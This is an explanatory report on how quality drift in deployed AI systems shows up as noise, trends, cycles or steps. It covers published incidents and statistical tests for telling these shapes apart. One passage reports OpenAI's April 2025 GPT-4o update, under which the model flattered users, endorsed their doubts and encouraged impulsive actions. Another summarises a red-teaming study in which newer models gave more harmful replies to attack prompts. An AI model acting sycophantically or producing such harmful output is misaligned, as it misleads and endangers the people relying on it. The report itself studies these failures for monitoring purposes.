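GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 73% over the period and GPT-5.5 averaged 72%. Suppose that, out of 100 tests, each model passes 20 half the time and gets the same result on the other 80 every day. Its score would then vary by about 2.2 points from run to run, and the difference between the two models would vary by about 3.2 points. With a true gap of one point, the weaker model would score higher on more than a third of days, even if neither model ever changed.

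There were also few runs to compare. According to the paper's schedule, GPT-5.5 ran weekly, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 ran "bi-weekly".

Two DeepSeek models had the largest fluctuations, but they can't process images and took only the 35 text tests. If individual test results are equally consistent, a score based on 35 tests varies about 1.7 times as much as one based on 100.

The scoring rules add other sources of variation. A correct answer fails if the model adds an explanation, which Anthropic's models often did. An answer that takes more than five minutes also fails, and Kimi K2.6 exceeded that limit 8% of the time. A busy server could therefore lower a model's score without making its answers worse.

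#### Why two weeks of daily runs can't reveal a cycle

This schedule can't reveal a daily cycle because every run starts at the same hour. A weekly cycle could appear, but two weeks contain only two repetitions of it, so a model that ran every day has just two readings for most days of the week. If each reading varies by 2.2 points, the average of two varies by about 1.6. The best and worst of the seven averages would typically differ by about four points through chance alone, which could easily look like a weekly rhythm on a plot.

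A longer series would help distinguish a weekly cycle from chance, because a real cycle would keep its low point on the same days while chance lows would move around. But with only one run a day, the team still couldn't directly measure how much scores vary when nothing has changed, so a difference between Monday and Tuesday could come from the date or from the randomness in a single run.

Repeated runs on the same night would show how much scores vary by chance. If scores vary more between nights than chance would explain, something other than the model's randomness is changing. Five runs a night would cost up to $250. A few runs at other hours would also begin to test for a daily cycle.

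## What causes step changes, and what did documented cases look like?

Step changes are better documented than oscillations because several AI companies have published accounts of changes that made their products worse. These accounts usually give dates but seldom the size of the change. In most of them, users noticed the problem before the company's own tests detected it.

A step change usually starts when somebody replaces or edits one part of a deployed system. That person may work for a different company from the people who watch the metric.

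### New model versions

When a team upgrades its model, every reply after the switch comes from the new version, so any difference between the versions appears as a step. In the best-known measurement of such a difference, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) gave the March and June versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 the same tasks, including saying whether a number is prime.

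Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reports that GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4% on a test of 500 primes. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected in a newsletter article, AI Snake Oil's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, that the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite". Because the test contained only primes, that change in guessing was enough to lower the score. When the test used 500 composite numbers instead, the decline disappeared, according to TechTalks' *The truth about ChatGPT’s degrading capabilities* (2023).

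In the revised version of their study, Chen and colleagues tested GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5 on 500 primes and 500 composites. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The June version of GPT-4 labeled nearly 99% of the numbers composite, and a model that labeled every number composite would score 50%.

The March version's 84% is also weaker evidence of skill than it looks. The researchers drew the composites from between 1,000 and 20,000, where about two-thirds of composites are even or end in 5. A rule that calls those numbers composite and all others prime would also score about 84%. The score alone doesn't prove that the March version did more than look at the last digit, but it probably did, because Chen and colleagues read eight of its worked answers and found the reasoning mostly sound.

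The clearest change was that GPT-4 stopped showing its working. The prompt included an instruction to think step by step, but the average reply shrank from 638 characters in March to 4 in June. The instruction raised the March version's accuracy by 24.4 percentage points and the June version's by 0.1. On a second arithmetic task, the June version again skipped the working, and accuracy fell from 83.6% in March to 35.2% in June.

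Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) conclude that there is no evidence GPT-4 lost capability. They argue that its behaviour changed for certain prompts, and that users needed slightly different prompts to bring the capability out. Either a change in behaviour or a loss of capability would lower the pass rate of a product built on the old prompt, but a new prompt can fix the drop only if the model still has the capability.

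#### A safety measure across eight models

An upgrade can also change a safety metric. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026) tested four models, and later a successor of each, on 726 prompts written by 26 professional red teamers, people who try to provoke a model into harmful output. Half of the prompts included an image. Human raters scored the harm in every reply from 1 to 5.

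| Older and newer model | Successful attacks, older | Successful attacks, newer | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-5 | 19% | 27% | +8 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9% | 19% | +10 |
| Pixtral 12B, Pixtral Large | 62% | 55% | −7 |
| Qwen VL Plus, Qwen Omni | 39% | 34% | −5 |

The step for one type of prompt can be larger than the step in the overall rate. Between GPT-4o and GPT-5, the success rate for prompts with images rose from 9% to 27%, while the rate for text-only prompts fell from 30% to 26%.

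Part of the rise for GPT and Claude may come from the newer versions refusing fewer requests outright, since raters gave refusals the lowest harm score. This resembles the dispute over primes, because a model that refuses less will show harmful behaviour that its predecessor may have been equally capable of. Users of the newer model would still receive more harmful replies to such prompts.

The raters also changed, from 17 people in the first round to 12 in the second. In the study's statistical model, the standard error is 0.24 for comparing GPT-5 with GPT-4o and about 0.07 for comparing two models from the first round. Two panels with no members in common would produce roughly that gap. But a stricter second panel would have raised all four rates, and two of them fell, so the change of raters can't explain the whole pattern.

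The sizes of these changes are less certain than their directions. Ford and colleagues give two sets of figures for the first round, and the table above uses the set that matches the changes they report. With the other set, the rises for GPT and Claude would be much larger and Qwen's improvement would disappear. The Claude comparison also skips at least one release, Sonnet 4, so the ten-point change may be the sum of several steps.

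### Updates behind an unchanged name

A vendor can change a model without changing the name customers use to request it. The customer's own change log then has no entry for the day the metric moves.

#### The materials series, November 2024

One such step appears in an 18-month series that ended in December 2025. In *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs*, Venugopal, Mahjoubi and Olivetti (2026) repeatedly asked four GPT models to predict the bandgaps of the same materials. A bandgap is the energy an electron needs before it can carry current, measured here in electronvolts (eV).

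GPT-4o's typical error averaged 1.9 eV over the series and deviated from that average by as much as 43%, or about 0.8 eV. The largest deviations for the other three models were 9% to 19%. Venugopal and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's 43% deviation to a change on 20 November 2024 in the endpoint, the address to which customers send their requests. They say performance shifted by nearly half a unit within a day, which is hard to reconcile with a deviation of 0.8 eV, so the size of the step is unclear.

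The researchers caught the step because they kept running an identical test, and they found the cause afterwards. They call the update undocumented but cite OpenAI as their source for it, so a customer who followed the company's notices might have known about it. They report no return to the earlier level. They advise recording the exact version and date of every test, or using a model with downloadable weights that nobody else can change.

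#### GPT-4o's flattery, April 2025

OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in the model's first year, all under the same name. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes one that went wrong and made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

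The company started the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday, usage and user feedback had made the problem clear. Late that night, engineers changed the system prompt (the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation) to reduce the harm. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that together these changes weakened the main signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

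Before launch, the automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched anyway. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI's account gives no figure for how much sycophancy rose. A team that tracked only user approval might have recorded this step as an improvement.

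#### GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026

Cummins-Mburu and colleagues, the GardenBench group, suspect a similar change in GPT-5.6 Sol, which may have become worse within days. In a trial of the benchmark from 20 to 28 July 2026, the model reached its highest score, almost 75%, on 26 July, but other models beat it again the next day. They also point to OpenAI's announcement on X on 29 July that it had altered the model since release to refine its performance.

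The dates don't support a strong conclusion. The trial ended the day before the announcement, so none of its data is known to come from after the change. The peak was also unremarkable, because the same model averaged 73% in August. Under the assumptions in the previous section, a score of this kind varies by about 2.2 points from run to run even if nothing changes.

### Prompts, settings and serving software

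The most detailed accounts are two post-mortems from Anthropic, which together cover six changes. The first covers three bugs in August and September 2025. The second, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, covers March and April 2026 and deals mainly with Claude Code, the company's coding agent.

| Began | Ended | What changed | Published size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 August 2025 | Fix deployed 4 September | Some Claude Sonnet 4 requests went to servers meant for very long texts | 0.8% of requests at first, 16% in the worst hour |
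| 25 August 2025 | 2 September | A wrong setting on some servers put stray characters into replies | None |
| 25 or 26 August 2025 | 4 to 12 September, depending on the model | New code for choosing each next word exposed a hidden bug | None |
| 4 March 2026 | 7 April | The default reasoning effort went from high to medium | "Slightly lower intelligence" in internal tests |
| 26 March 2026 | 10 April | A bug kept deleting the agent's earlier reasoning | None |
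| 16 April 2026 | 20 April | A new system prompt limited the length of replies | A 3% drop on one evaluation |

#### The bugs of 2025

With the third bug, a correct repair caused a step change. In December 2024, engineers found that Claude sometimes dropped the most likely next token (a word or part of a word) when it ran on TPUs, a type of chip made by Google. This happened because two stages of the calculation used different numerical precision and could identify different tokens as the most likely. The engineers added a workaround.

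In August 2025 they fixed the mismatch and removed the workaround, which had been hiding another bug. A shortcut for quickly finding the most likely tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results. This depended on things such as the batch size and which operations ran before or after, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

Users began to complain in early August. Anthropic at first couldn't distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback, and opened an investigation in late August. Its evaluations had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy controls also limited which conversations the engineers could read. Anthropic had mitigated all the known causes by 12 September and marked the incident resolved on 17 September, according to its status page for the incident, *Model output quality* (2025).

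#### The changes to Claude Code in 2026

The first of the 2026 changes was deliberate. At high effort, the model sometimes thought for so long that the program appeared to have frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort slightly reduced quality and saved a lot of time on most tasks, so the company made medium the default and told users why. Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people stayed on the default, and after about five weeks the company reversed the decision.

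The deletion bug came from an attempt to save money and time. If a user left a session idle for more than an hour, the software was supposed to clear the old reasoning once. Instead, it cleared reasoning on every later turn, so the agent kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. A single release on 26 March therefore caused some sessions to get steadily worse as they went on.

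Code reviews, automated tests and the staff's own use of the product all missed this bug. It affected only sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce inside the company. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week.

The length limits had passed several weeks of testing before their release. Anthropic found the problem later by removing lines from the system prompt one at a time and running a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company withdrew the limits in its next release.

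### Broken data feeds

A break in the data can stop a model from completing any runs, even if the model and the code around it haven't changed. This happened with the renamed scan at the Mayo Clinic, described in the section on sustained drift. A monitor that scores only completed runs would have had nothing to score, so it helps to chart the number of runs as well as their quality.

Other broken feeds cause a gradual decline. Suppose the link that copies new help-centre articles to the support assistant fails one night. The assistant's saved copies are still correct the next morning, so its replies are just as good and the pass rate doesn't drop. It then falls gradually as the company changes its products and policies and more of the copies go out of date.

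### When a step looks like a slope

The overall pass rate shows a step only when a change reaches everyone at about the same time. If the change reaches only some requests, the overall rate shifts by $w(t)\,\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the change in the pass rate for an affected request and $w(t)$ is the share of requests affected at time $t$. A steadily growing share therefore produces a slope, as with the 50 support assistants in the section on sustained drift.

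Anthropic's routing bug was nearly invisible for more than three weeks. It misrouted 0.8% of requests at first, until a load-balancing change on 29 August raised the share, which peaked at 16% in the worst hour of 31 August. The company hasn't published $\Delta$, so suppose that misrouted requests passed 70% of the time instead of 90%. The average pass rate would have fallen by 0.16 percentage points at first and by 3.2 points in the worst hour.

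A weekly sample of 200 conversations would have contained one or two misrouted ones in early August. With a standard error of 2.1 points, none of the charts in the second section could have detected a 0.16-point shift within a few weeks. The team would have seen a change at the end of the month and looked for a cause from around that time.

Individual users' experiences differed from the average because the routing was "sticky", meaning that once a request went to the wrong server, follow-up requests were likely to go there too. About 30% of Claude Code users in this period had at least one message misrouted. Some of them would have seen a sudden, lasting drop in quality, while other users saw no change. Anthropic describes the resulting complaints as confusing and contradictory.

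Repairs also spread gradually. The company deployed the routing fix on 4 September and finished installing it on its own platform and Google's by 16 September, and on Amazon's by 18 September. A customer's chart could therefore show a slow recovery even though the engineers had corrected the code in a single day.

Whether a rollout looks like a step depends on how often the team measures. OpenAI's sycophancy update took two days to reach everyone, which looks like a step on a weekly chart and a short slope on an hourly one. More careful releases will make this ambiguity more common. After the Claude Code problems, Anthropic promised gradual rollouts for any change that might reduce the model's intelligence. Gradual rollouts limit the harm from a bad release, but they spread the change in the overall metric over a longer time.

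The team can solve this by recording which version, server and settings handled each request. It can then estimate $\Delta$ directly by comparing affected and unaffected requests from the same day, even while $w(t)$ is still rising.

#### A slope without a faulty release

Sometimes $w(t)$ rises because users change their habits. In autumn 2025, users complained that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, was getting worse. OpenAI's *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (2025) reports that a team investigated full-time for a week and found no single large cause.

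Compaction was one of the smaller causes. When a conversation grows too long for the model to process, Codex summarises it and starts again from the summary. OpenAI's tests confirmed that performance fell with each compaction in a session, and the share of sessions that used compaction was growing. Average performance could therefore decline gradually even though compaction worked no worse than before.

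The team also tested each type of hardware and looked for links between hourly user retention and factors such as the model, software version and server cluster. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, so OpenAI removed it. A sampling bug that made the model switch languages mid-sentence had affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. The team ruled out the prompt changes of the previous two months. OpenAI also improved compaction and advised users to keep their conversations short.

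### When several steps overlap

When faults overlap, it is hard to tell when each one began. Negative reports about Claude spiked on 29 August 2025, 24 days after the routing bug began and three or four days after the other two. Anthropic didn't immediately connect the spike with that day's traffic change, which seemed routine. By then, a bad reply from Sonnet 4 could have come from the routing bug, the stray-character bug or possibly the token-selection bug, though engineers never reproduced the last one on that model.

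The 2026 changes to Claude Code began and ended on six different dates within 47 days. Suppose each had lowered the support assistant's score by two points while it lasted. Starting on 4 March, the true weekly averages would be 88%, 88%, 88%, 86.3%, 86.3%, 89.4% and 88.9%, and then 90% again. On a chart, this would look like a dip with an uneven recovery.

The monitors from the second section would probably have missed it. Without sampling noise, none of these averages would come near the Shewhart chart's lower limit of 83.6%, and the CUSUM total would peak at 8.1, short of its limit of 10.6. Noise could push either chart over its limit, but the date of the alarm would then be weak evidence of when any one change began.

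Two changes can also happen on the same day. Anthropic released the length limits on 16 April together with Opus 4.7, so users who moved to the new model that day also got a new prompt. A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effects of the two changes. Anthropic separated them by removing the instruction while keeping the model fixed, and found that the prompt caused the problem on both models.

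### Which steps become public

Companies tend to write post-mortems after many users have complained. They are less likely to write one about a small step, an improvement or a failure that users blame on themselves. The published cases therefore can't show how often steps occur or how large they usually are. They probably also make steps look easier to explain than they are, since a company has little to publish when it finds no cause. The largest jump in the interview agent's scores, for example, matched no logged release.

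Outsiders can rarely check what the companies report, but Codex is a partial exception. *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, by a developer writing as johnzfitch, traces a regression to a security change that OpenAI released in the Codex command-line program on 1 October 2025. The developer reported the cause, with a way to reproduce it, on 8 January 2026, and a fix followed that month. This is one person's account of their own discovery. If it is right, the step lasted more than three months, and the team of engineers whose investigation OpenAI published on 31 October missed the fault.

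## How can one shape be told from another?

A team that has ruled out noise and a change in grading still has to work out whether the drift is a sustained trend, an oscillation or a step change. It should compare the shapes statistically last, because two easier checks are often enough.

### The change log and the subgroups

The first check is to mark every known change on the chart, using a change log. The log should cover code, data, feature definitions, model, prompt and environment, which are the parts of a deployed system listed in *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (Alenezi, 2026). It will still have gaps, because providers don't always issue a changelog when they update hosted models (*AI Assurance*, 2026).

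A match between a drop and a log entry is weaker evidence of a cause when the log has many entries. If the team releases something every two weeks, every date is within a week of a release, so any step will appear to have a cause.

The second check is to plot the metric by subgroup. Suppose a release in week 13 affected only the mobile app, which handles a quarter of conversations, and cut the app's pass rate by 20 points. The overall rate falls by five points, or 2.4 standard errors of a weekly reading. Among the 50 mobile conversations in each weekly sample, the 20-point fall is 4.7 standard errors, while the pass rate for the other conversations doesn't change.

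Teams sometimes look for causes by comparing the pass rate with another series, such as the number of help-centre articles. This is risky because two unrelated series that both trend are usually correlated. *On spurious regressions with trending variables* (2016) explains that breaks in the two series can also produce a false relationship. In its simulations, adding the trend and the break to the regression removed the problem.

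### Tests for a trend

If neither check gives an answer, the team has to work from the shape of the series. A case where the answer is known shows how the usual tests behave. Suppose the assistant's true pass rate is 90% for 12 weeks and 85% for the next 12, and the noise in each weekly reading is still 2.1 points.

The simplest trend test fits a straight line and divides its slope by the slope's standard error:

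$$SE_{\text{slope}} = \frac{SE}{\sqrt{\sum_t (t-\bar{t})^2}}$$

For 24 weekly readings, the sum is 1,150 and the standard error is 0.063 points a week. The test assumes that the noise is independent from week to week and that any trend is linear.

The Mann-Kendall test drops the second assumption. It compares every pair of readings and counts how often the later one is higher, minus how often it is lower:

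$$S = \sum_{i<j} \mathrm{sign}(y_j - y_i)$$

With 24 readings, there are 276 pairs. If nothing has changed, $S$ is zero on average, with a standard deviation of 40. Because only the order of the readings matters, one extreme week has little effect on $S$, and a decline that levels off counts as much as a straight one. The noise must still be independent from one reading to the next.

### Searching for a date or a period

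To test for a step in a given week, the team compares the squared errors around one overall average with those around separate averages before and after that week. Dividing the reduction in squared errors by the noise variance gives an F statistic. In a long series with no change, F exceeds 3.8 about 5% of the time.

That cut-off is right only if the team picked the week beforehand, for example from the change log. If the team tries every week and keeps the one with the largest F, a large value is much more likely to occur by chance. The sup-F test therefore uses the distribution of the largest F over all the dates tried, for which Donald Andrews published critical values in 1993. If the search leaves out the first and last 15% of readings, the 5% cut-off is about 8.7, more than twice the value for a single date. *Changepoint Detection As Model Selection* (Grantham, Clarke and Shi, 2026)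 describes a related test that uses the largest cumulative deviation from the overall mean and also needs critical values for a maximum.

The basic sup-F test assumes one stable level before the change, another after it, and independent noise throughout. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that streams of language-model interactions may need a more general version that allows each observation to depend on earlier ones and behaviour to keep shifting after the change.

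Searching for a cycle raises the same problem. The usual tool is a periodogram, which is the power spectrum from the section on oscillation, calculated on the whole series at once. With 24 weekly readings, there are 11 separate frequencies to test, with cycles ranging from 24 weeks down to just over two weeks. In pure noise of known size, the power at any one frequency exceeds three times its average 5% of the time, but the chance that at least one of the 11 does so is 43%. Reducing that chance to 5% requires a cut-off of 5.4 times the average.

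The periodogram needs evenly spaced readings and a cycle with a fixed period. When the swings are irregular, as with the discount tool that fails during sales, comparing sale days with other days would work better.

The table gives typical results for the series with the step in the middle, treating the size of the noise as known.

| Test | Typical result | 5% cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Regression slope | 5.0 standard errors below zero | 2.0 |
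| Mann-Kendall | 3.2 standard deviations below zero | 2.0 |
| Sup-F | 35 | 8.7 |
| Highest periodogram peak | 15 times the noise average | 5.4 |

All four tests give a significant result, even though the series has no trend or cycle. Each test compares one shape with a flat line, so a significant result is evidence that the level changed, but not that the change had that shape. A team that runs only a trend test will therefore tend to mistake other kinds of drift for trends.

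### Comparing five descriptions of the same step

To choose between shapes, the team has to fit them all to the same readings and compare them directly. The best fit alone is a poor guide, because a description with more adjustable parameters can follow the noise more closely. The Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, adds a penalty for each parameter:

$$BIC = -2\log L + k\log n$$

$L$ is the likelihood of the readings under the fitted description, $k$ is the number of parameters and $n$ is the number of readings. We choose the description with the lowest score. If the noise is normal and its variance is known, the first term is the sum of squared errors divided by that variance, plus a constant that is the same for every description. With 24 readings, each parameter adds 3.2 to the score.

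The line does surprisingly well. The true levels are 2.5 points either side of their mean of 87.5%, so the squared deviations add up to 24 × 2.5² = 150. The best straight line through them falls by 360/1,150 = 0.31 points a week and accounts for

$$\frac{360^2}{1150} = 112.7$$

of the 150, or 75%. It misses the other 37.3. The noise variance is 4.5 squared points, so this poor fit adds only 37.3/4.5 = 8.3 to the line's score. Noise contributes another 22 on average and the two parameters cost 6.4, for a total of about 37.

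The other scores below come from similar calculations. They are approximate averages over many possible series with the same step.

| Description | Parameters | Share of the step's variance captured | Average BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 1 | 0% | 60 |
| Line | 2 | 75% | 37 |
| Step | 3 (two levels and a date) | 100% | 31 |
| Sinusoid | 4 (mean, amplitude, starting point and period) | 87% | 37 |
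| Random walk plus noise | 2 (starting level and rate of movement) | – | 40 |

The flat description is clearly wrong. Among the others, the step does best, by about six, and a sinusoid with a 29-week period does as well as the line.

Shi, Beaulieu and colleagues (2021), in *Changepoint Detection*, use a formula that turns BIC scores into rough probabilities, assuming that all the candidates were equally plausible beforehand:

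$$p_i = \frac{\exp(-\Delta_i/2)}{\sum_r \exp(-\Delta_r/2)}$$

$\Delta_i$ is the gap between a description's score and the lowest score. For the average scores in the table, the step description has a probability of about 90%.

The result for an individual series can easily differ, because the gap between the scores for the line and the step typically varies by about six points from one series to the next. The line would have the lower score in roughly 15% of series, even though the true shape is a step. In about half of series, the odds in favour of the step over the line would be less than 20 to 1.

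If the change log has an entry for week 13, the team doesn't have to estimate the date of the step. The step then has only two parameters, the average gap grows to about eight, and the line beats the step in only 7% of series. This works only if the team takes the date from the log before looking for the drop.

More data also helps. By week 36, the fitted line would be at 80%, while the step would still be at 85%. Twelve more weeks at 85% would double the average gap to about 12. Grading 400 conversations a week from the start instead of 200 would raise it to about 14, if sampling is the only source of noise.

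The choice of penalty also affects how many changes are detected. Shi and colleagues avoid the Akaike information criterion, a common alternative with a lighter penalty, because it often overestimates the number of changes. Besides BIC, they use minimum description length, whose penalty also depends on where the changes fall.

### Shapes that imitate one another

#### Part of a slow cycle

Half of a slow cycle, from peak to trough, is almost a straight line. If the assistant's pass rate has a yearly cycle, it falls for 26 weeks, and a straight line explains 98.6% of the variance in that half-year. If the rate swings five percentage points either side of its mean, with the usual noise, the line's imperfect fit raises its BIC by only about one point, which is less than the penalty for one extra parameter. No test on those 26 readings could reliably tell the cycle from a sustained trend. The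 team needs readings from the same months of another year, or an independent record of the suspected cause, such as the volume of returns.

#### Several steps

A straight line fits a series of steps better as the number of steps grows. For $L$ equally spaced levels of equal length, the line explains $1 - 1/L^2$ of the variance, which is 75% for two levels (a single step), 89% for three and 94% for four.

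A steady trend can also be mistaken for a series of steps. Shi and colleagues analysed a record of average temperatures in central England that goes back to 1659. When they allowed only changes in level, the fitted description rose towards the present in a series of steps. They then simulated 500 series with a steady trend as weak as the one in the record since 1772. BIC selected the correct description, the one with a trend, in only 18% of them and the steps in the rest. They recommend including a trend among the candidates whenever there is any suspicion of one.

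The estimated date of a change can also depend on the shape a team assumes. In the full temperature record, the latest change was dated to 1988 with statistical models that allowed both a trend and a jump, but to 1973 with a model made of connected straight lines. A support team that looks for a cause around the estimated date could therefore search the wrong part of its log.

#### Random walks and correlated noise

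A random walk can look like a trend or a step because the effects of its past movements never fade. Averaged over many random walks, the best-fitting straight line accounts for 60% of the squared variation around the mean, even though the walks have no underlying trend.

Economists use unit root tests to distinguish a random walk from a series that returns to a stable path. Standard tests can mislead if the series contains a break. *Can Renewable Energy Mitigate Inflationary Pressures from Energy Imports?* (2026), a study of Türkiye, therefore uses the Zivot-Andrews test, which looks for one break in the level, the trend or both.

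Even tests designed for breaks need long series. *Unit Root Testing with Slowly Varying Trends* (2020) simulated stable series with a sharp break, in which each reading kept 90% of the previous deviation. Several versions of the test correctly rejected a random walk in only 3% to 17% of cases with 100 readings, and in 36% to 88% with 300 readings, or almost six years of weekly data. These cases were hard because the deviations faded slowly. A random walk should be easier to rule out if the assistant's weekly errors are nearly independent.

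Milder correlation between successive readings can also produce what looks like a change. Grantham and colleagues discuss an apparent acceleration in global warming after the 1970s. Once the analysis allows for a correlation of about 0.53, the acceleration is no longer statistically significant, and it would have to be at least 55% larger to be detectable.

Some methods allow a series to have both wandering and steps. *Drift vs Shift* (2022) first fits a flexible random-walk curve to the series, then checks how well zero, one, two or more steps reproduce that curve. In a simulated series with two steps, the curve followed the level but didn't show clearly when the steps happened. Adding the first step improved the match sharply, as did adding the second, but further steps hardly improved it, which pointed to two steps.

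### ADWIN

The methods so far analyse a finished series, whereas ADWIN (adaptive windowing) looks for changes as data arrives. Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, designed it so that users don't have to guess how quickly the data will change.

A fixed window forces that guess. According to *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026), a large window can miss rapid changes and a small one can miss gradual changes. ADWIN instead keeps a window that grows while the data looks stable. After each new observation, it splits the window into an older and a newer part in different places and compares the two averages. It signals a change if they differ by more than

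$$\epsilon = \sqrt{\frac{1}{2m}\ln\frac{4|W|}{\delta}}, \qquad \frac{1}{m} = \frac{1}{n_{\text{old}}} + \frac{1}{n_{\text{new}}}$$

Here $|W|$ is the number of observations in the window, $n_{\text{old}}$ and $n_{\text{new}}$ are the sizes of the two parts, and $\delta$ controls the false-alarm rate. When the cut-off is exceeded, ADWIN drops the older part and keeps the newer one. The $|W|$ inside the logarithm makes the cut-off stricter to account for the search over split points, since a longer window has more places to split.

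This bound is conservative because it holds for any scores between 0 and 1. With $\delta$ at 0.002, a fall from 90% to 85% would exceed it only after about 6,850 graded conversations on each side of the change, or about 34 weeks on each side at 200 a week. The CUSUM from the second section would detect a fall of this size in about four weeks. Common software versions of ADWIN use a tighter bound that accounts for the scores' actual spread, but the method still suits streams of thousands of scored items better than a small weekly sample.

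ADWIN does not identify the shape of a change. A single step often causes it to cut its data window once, and a long decline often causes several cuts, but noise or a slow response can make the two hard to tell apart. ADWIN also discards old data, so it compares the present with the recent past, not with the launch baseline.

### Benchmarks by type of drift

Two recent benchmarks compare ADWIN with other detectors on known changes. In both, most detectors did worse on gradual drift than on abrupt drift.

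In *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026) tested 14 detectors on seven real datasets. They shuffled each dataset to remove any existing drift, then inserted one change at a random point. They used four kinds of change, including relabelling one class and reordering the input features. In the gradual version, the share of altered examples rose linearly from zero to 100%, as in a staged rollout.

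The table shows average results for four of the detectors, with ranges across the four kinds of change. Recall is the share of changes a detector caught, and precision is the share of its alarms that were correct.

| Detector | Recall, abrupt | Recall, gradual | Precision, gradual |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADWIN | 40–55% | 10–34% | 3–10% |
| SEED | 29–93% | 19–87% | 9–33% |
| CUSUM | 2–26% | 2–17% | 2–13% |
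| RDDM | 11–33% | 99–100% | 7–8% |

RDDM, which monitors a classifier's error rate, seems to do far better on gradual drift, but over 90% of its alarms were false. SEED, which compares older and newer blocks of data much as ADWIN does, had one of the best balances of recall and precision.

The comparison between abrupt and gradual drift is less clear than the summary suggests. For gradual drift, Cerqueira and colleagues accepted alarms during the transition and for an equally long period afterwards, which gave the detectors twice as much time as they had for abrupt drift. The longer window may partly explain why nearly every detector had a higher combined score for gradual drift on three synthetic streams in the paper's appendix.

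Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, tested ten detectors on 16 streams. ADWIN caught the most changes but was prone to false alarms, and no detector was best on every measure. They left all settings at their defaults, whereas Cerqueira and colleagues tuned each detector on other datasets. This difference may explain why the DDM detector raised few false alarms in one benchmark and a great many in the gradual tests of the other.

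A detector's results also depend on the model it monitors. On one stream with gradual drift, Iovine and colleagues compared ADWIN, CUSUM and DDM using a ratio that is higher when detection is quicker and false alarms are rarer. DDM scored highest of the three with one classifier (29.6) and lowest with another (1.1).

The scoring may also penalise useful behaviour. *How well does Classification Accuracy capture Concept Drift Detection Quality?* (2026) found that repeated alarms during a slow change can improve a classifier's accuracy while worsening the detector's score.

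There is less evidence about the shapes in the first section. Cerqueira and colleagues left out incremental drift, the closest match to a sustained decline, and they used single changes that never reversed, so they did not test oscillation. Oscillation could be even harder to detect for monitors that accumulate evidence. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026), which presents one such monitor, warns that it may raise an alarm late or not at all when deviations reverse quickly.

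Results for language models are also discouraging so far. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) applied detectors to long dialogues with changes at known points. In one study, the best configuration detected 6.7% of the changes. In another, even the dialogues meant to show stable behaviour deteriorated from the first turn, so they had no stable period to use as a baseline.

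## How long must a system be watched before each shape can be detected?

The time a team needs to detect a change depends on the change's size and shape and on the noise in each reading. For the support assistant, a five-point step takes about two weekly readings to detect, a decline of half a point a week takes about 12, and a swing of two points either side of the average takes at least 18. These figures assume independent readings, a known launch baseline, and a single test scheduled in advance.

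### Where the factor of 2.8 comes from

A test with a 5% false-alarm rate raises an alarm when the estimated change is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. A true change of 1.96 standard errors would trigger the alarm only half the time, because noise is as likely to shrink the estimate as to enlarge it.

To trigger the alarm 80% of the time, the true change must be 0.84 standard errors above the alarm threshold, because a normally distributed estimate falls more than 0.84 standard errors below the true value only 20% of the time. Adding this to the threshold gives 2.8 standard errors, so the team needs enough readings that the change it wants to detect is at least 2.8 times the standard error.

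### A formula for each shape

**Step.** If each reading has noise $s$, the average of $m$ readings has a standard error of $s/\sqrt{m}$. A step of size $d$ from a known baseline therefore needs

$$m \ge \left(\frac{2.8\,s}{d}\right)^2$$

With $s$ at 2.1 points, a five-point step needs 1.4 readings, which rounds up to two. One reading would detect it about 65% of the time and two about 92%. (The noise is slightly larger at a pass rate of 85%, which reduces the second figure to 88%.)

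**Line.** Gerrodette (1987), in *A Power Analysis for Detecting Trends*, worked out the equivalent formula for wildlife surveys. The standard error of a slope is $s$ divided by $\sqrt{\sum(t-\bar{t})^2}$, as in the previous section. For $n$ evenly spaced readings, that sum equals $n(n-1)(n+1)/12$, or roughly $n^3/12$. A slope of $b$ per reading therefore needs

$$n \ge \sqrt[3]{12\left(\frac{2.8\,s}{b}\right)^2}$$

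For half a point a week, this gives 11.9. The exact sum confirms that 12 readings are enough and 11 are not.

This formula estimates the starting level from the same readings, so it doesn't use the baseline. If the team knows the baseline and that the decline began at launch, eight weeks are enough.

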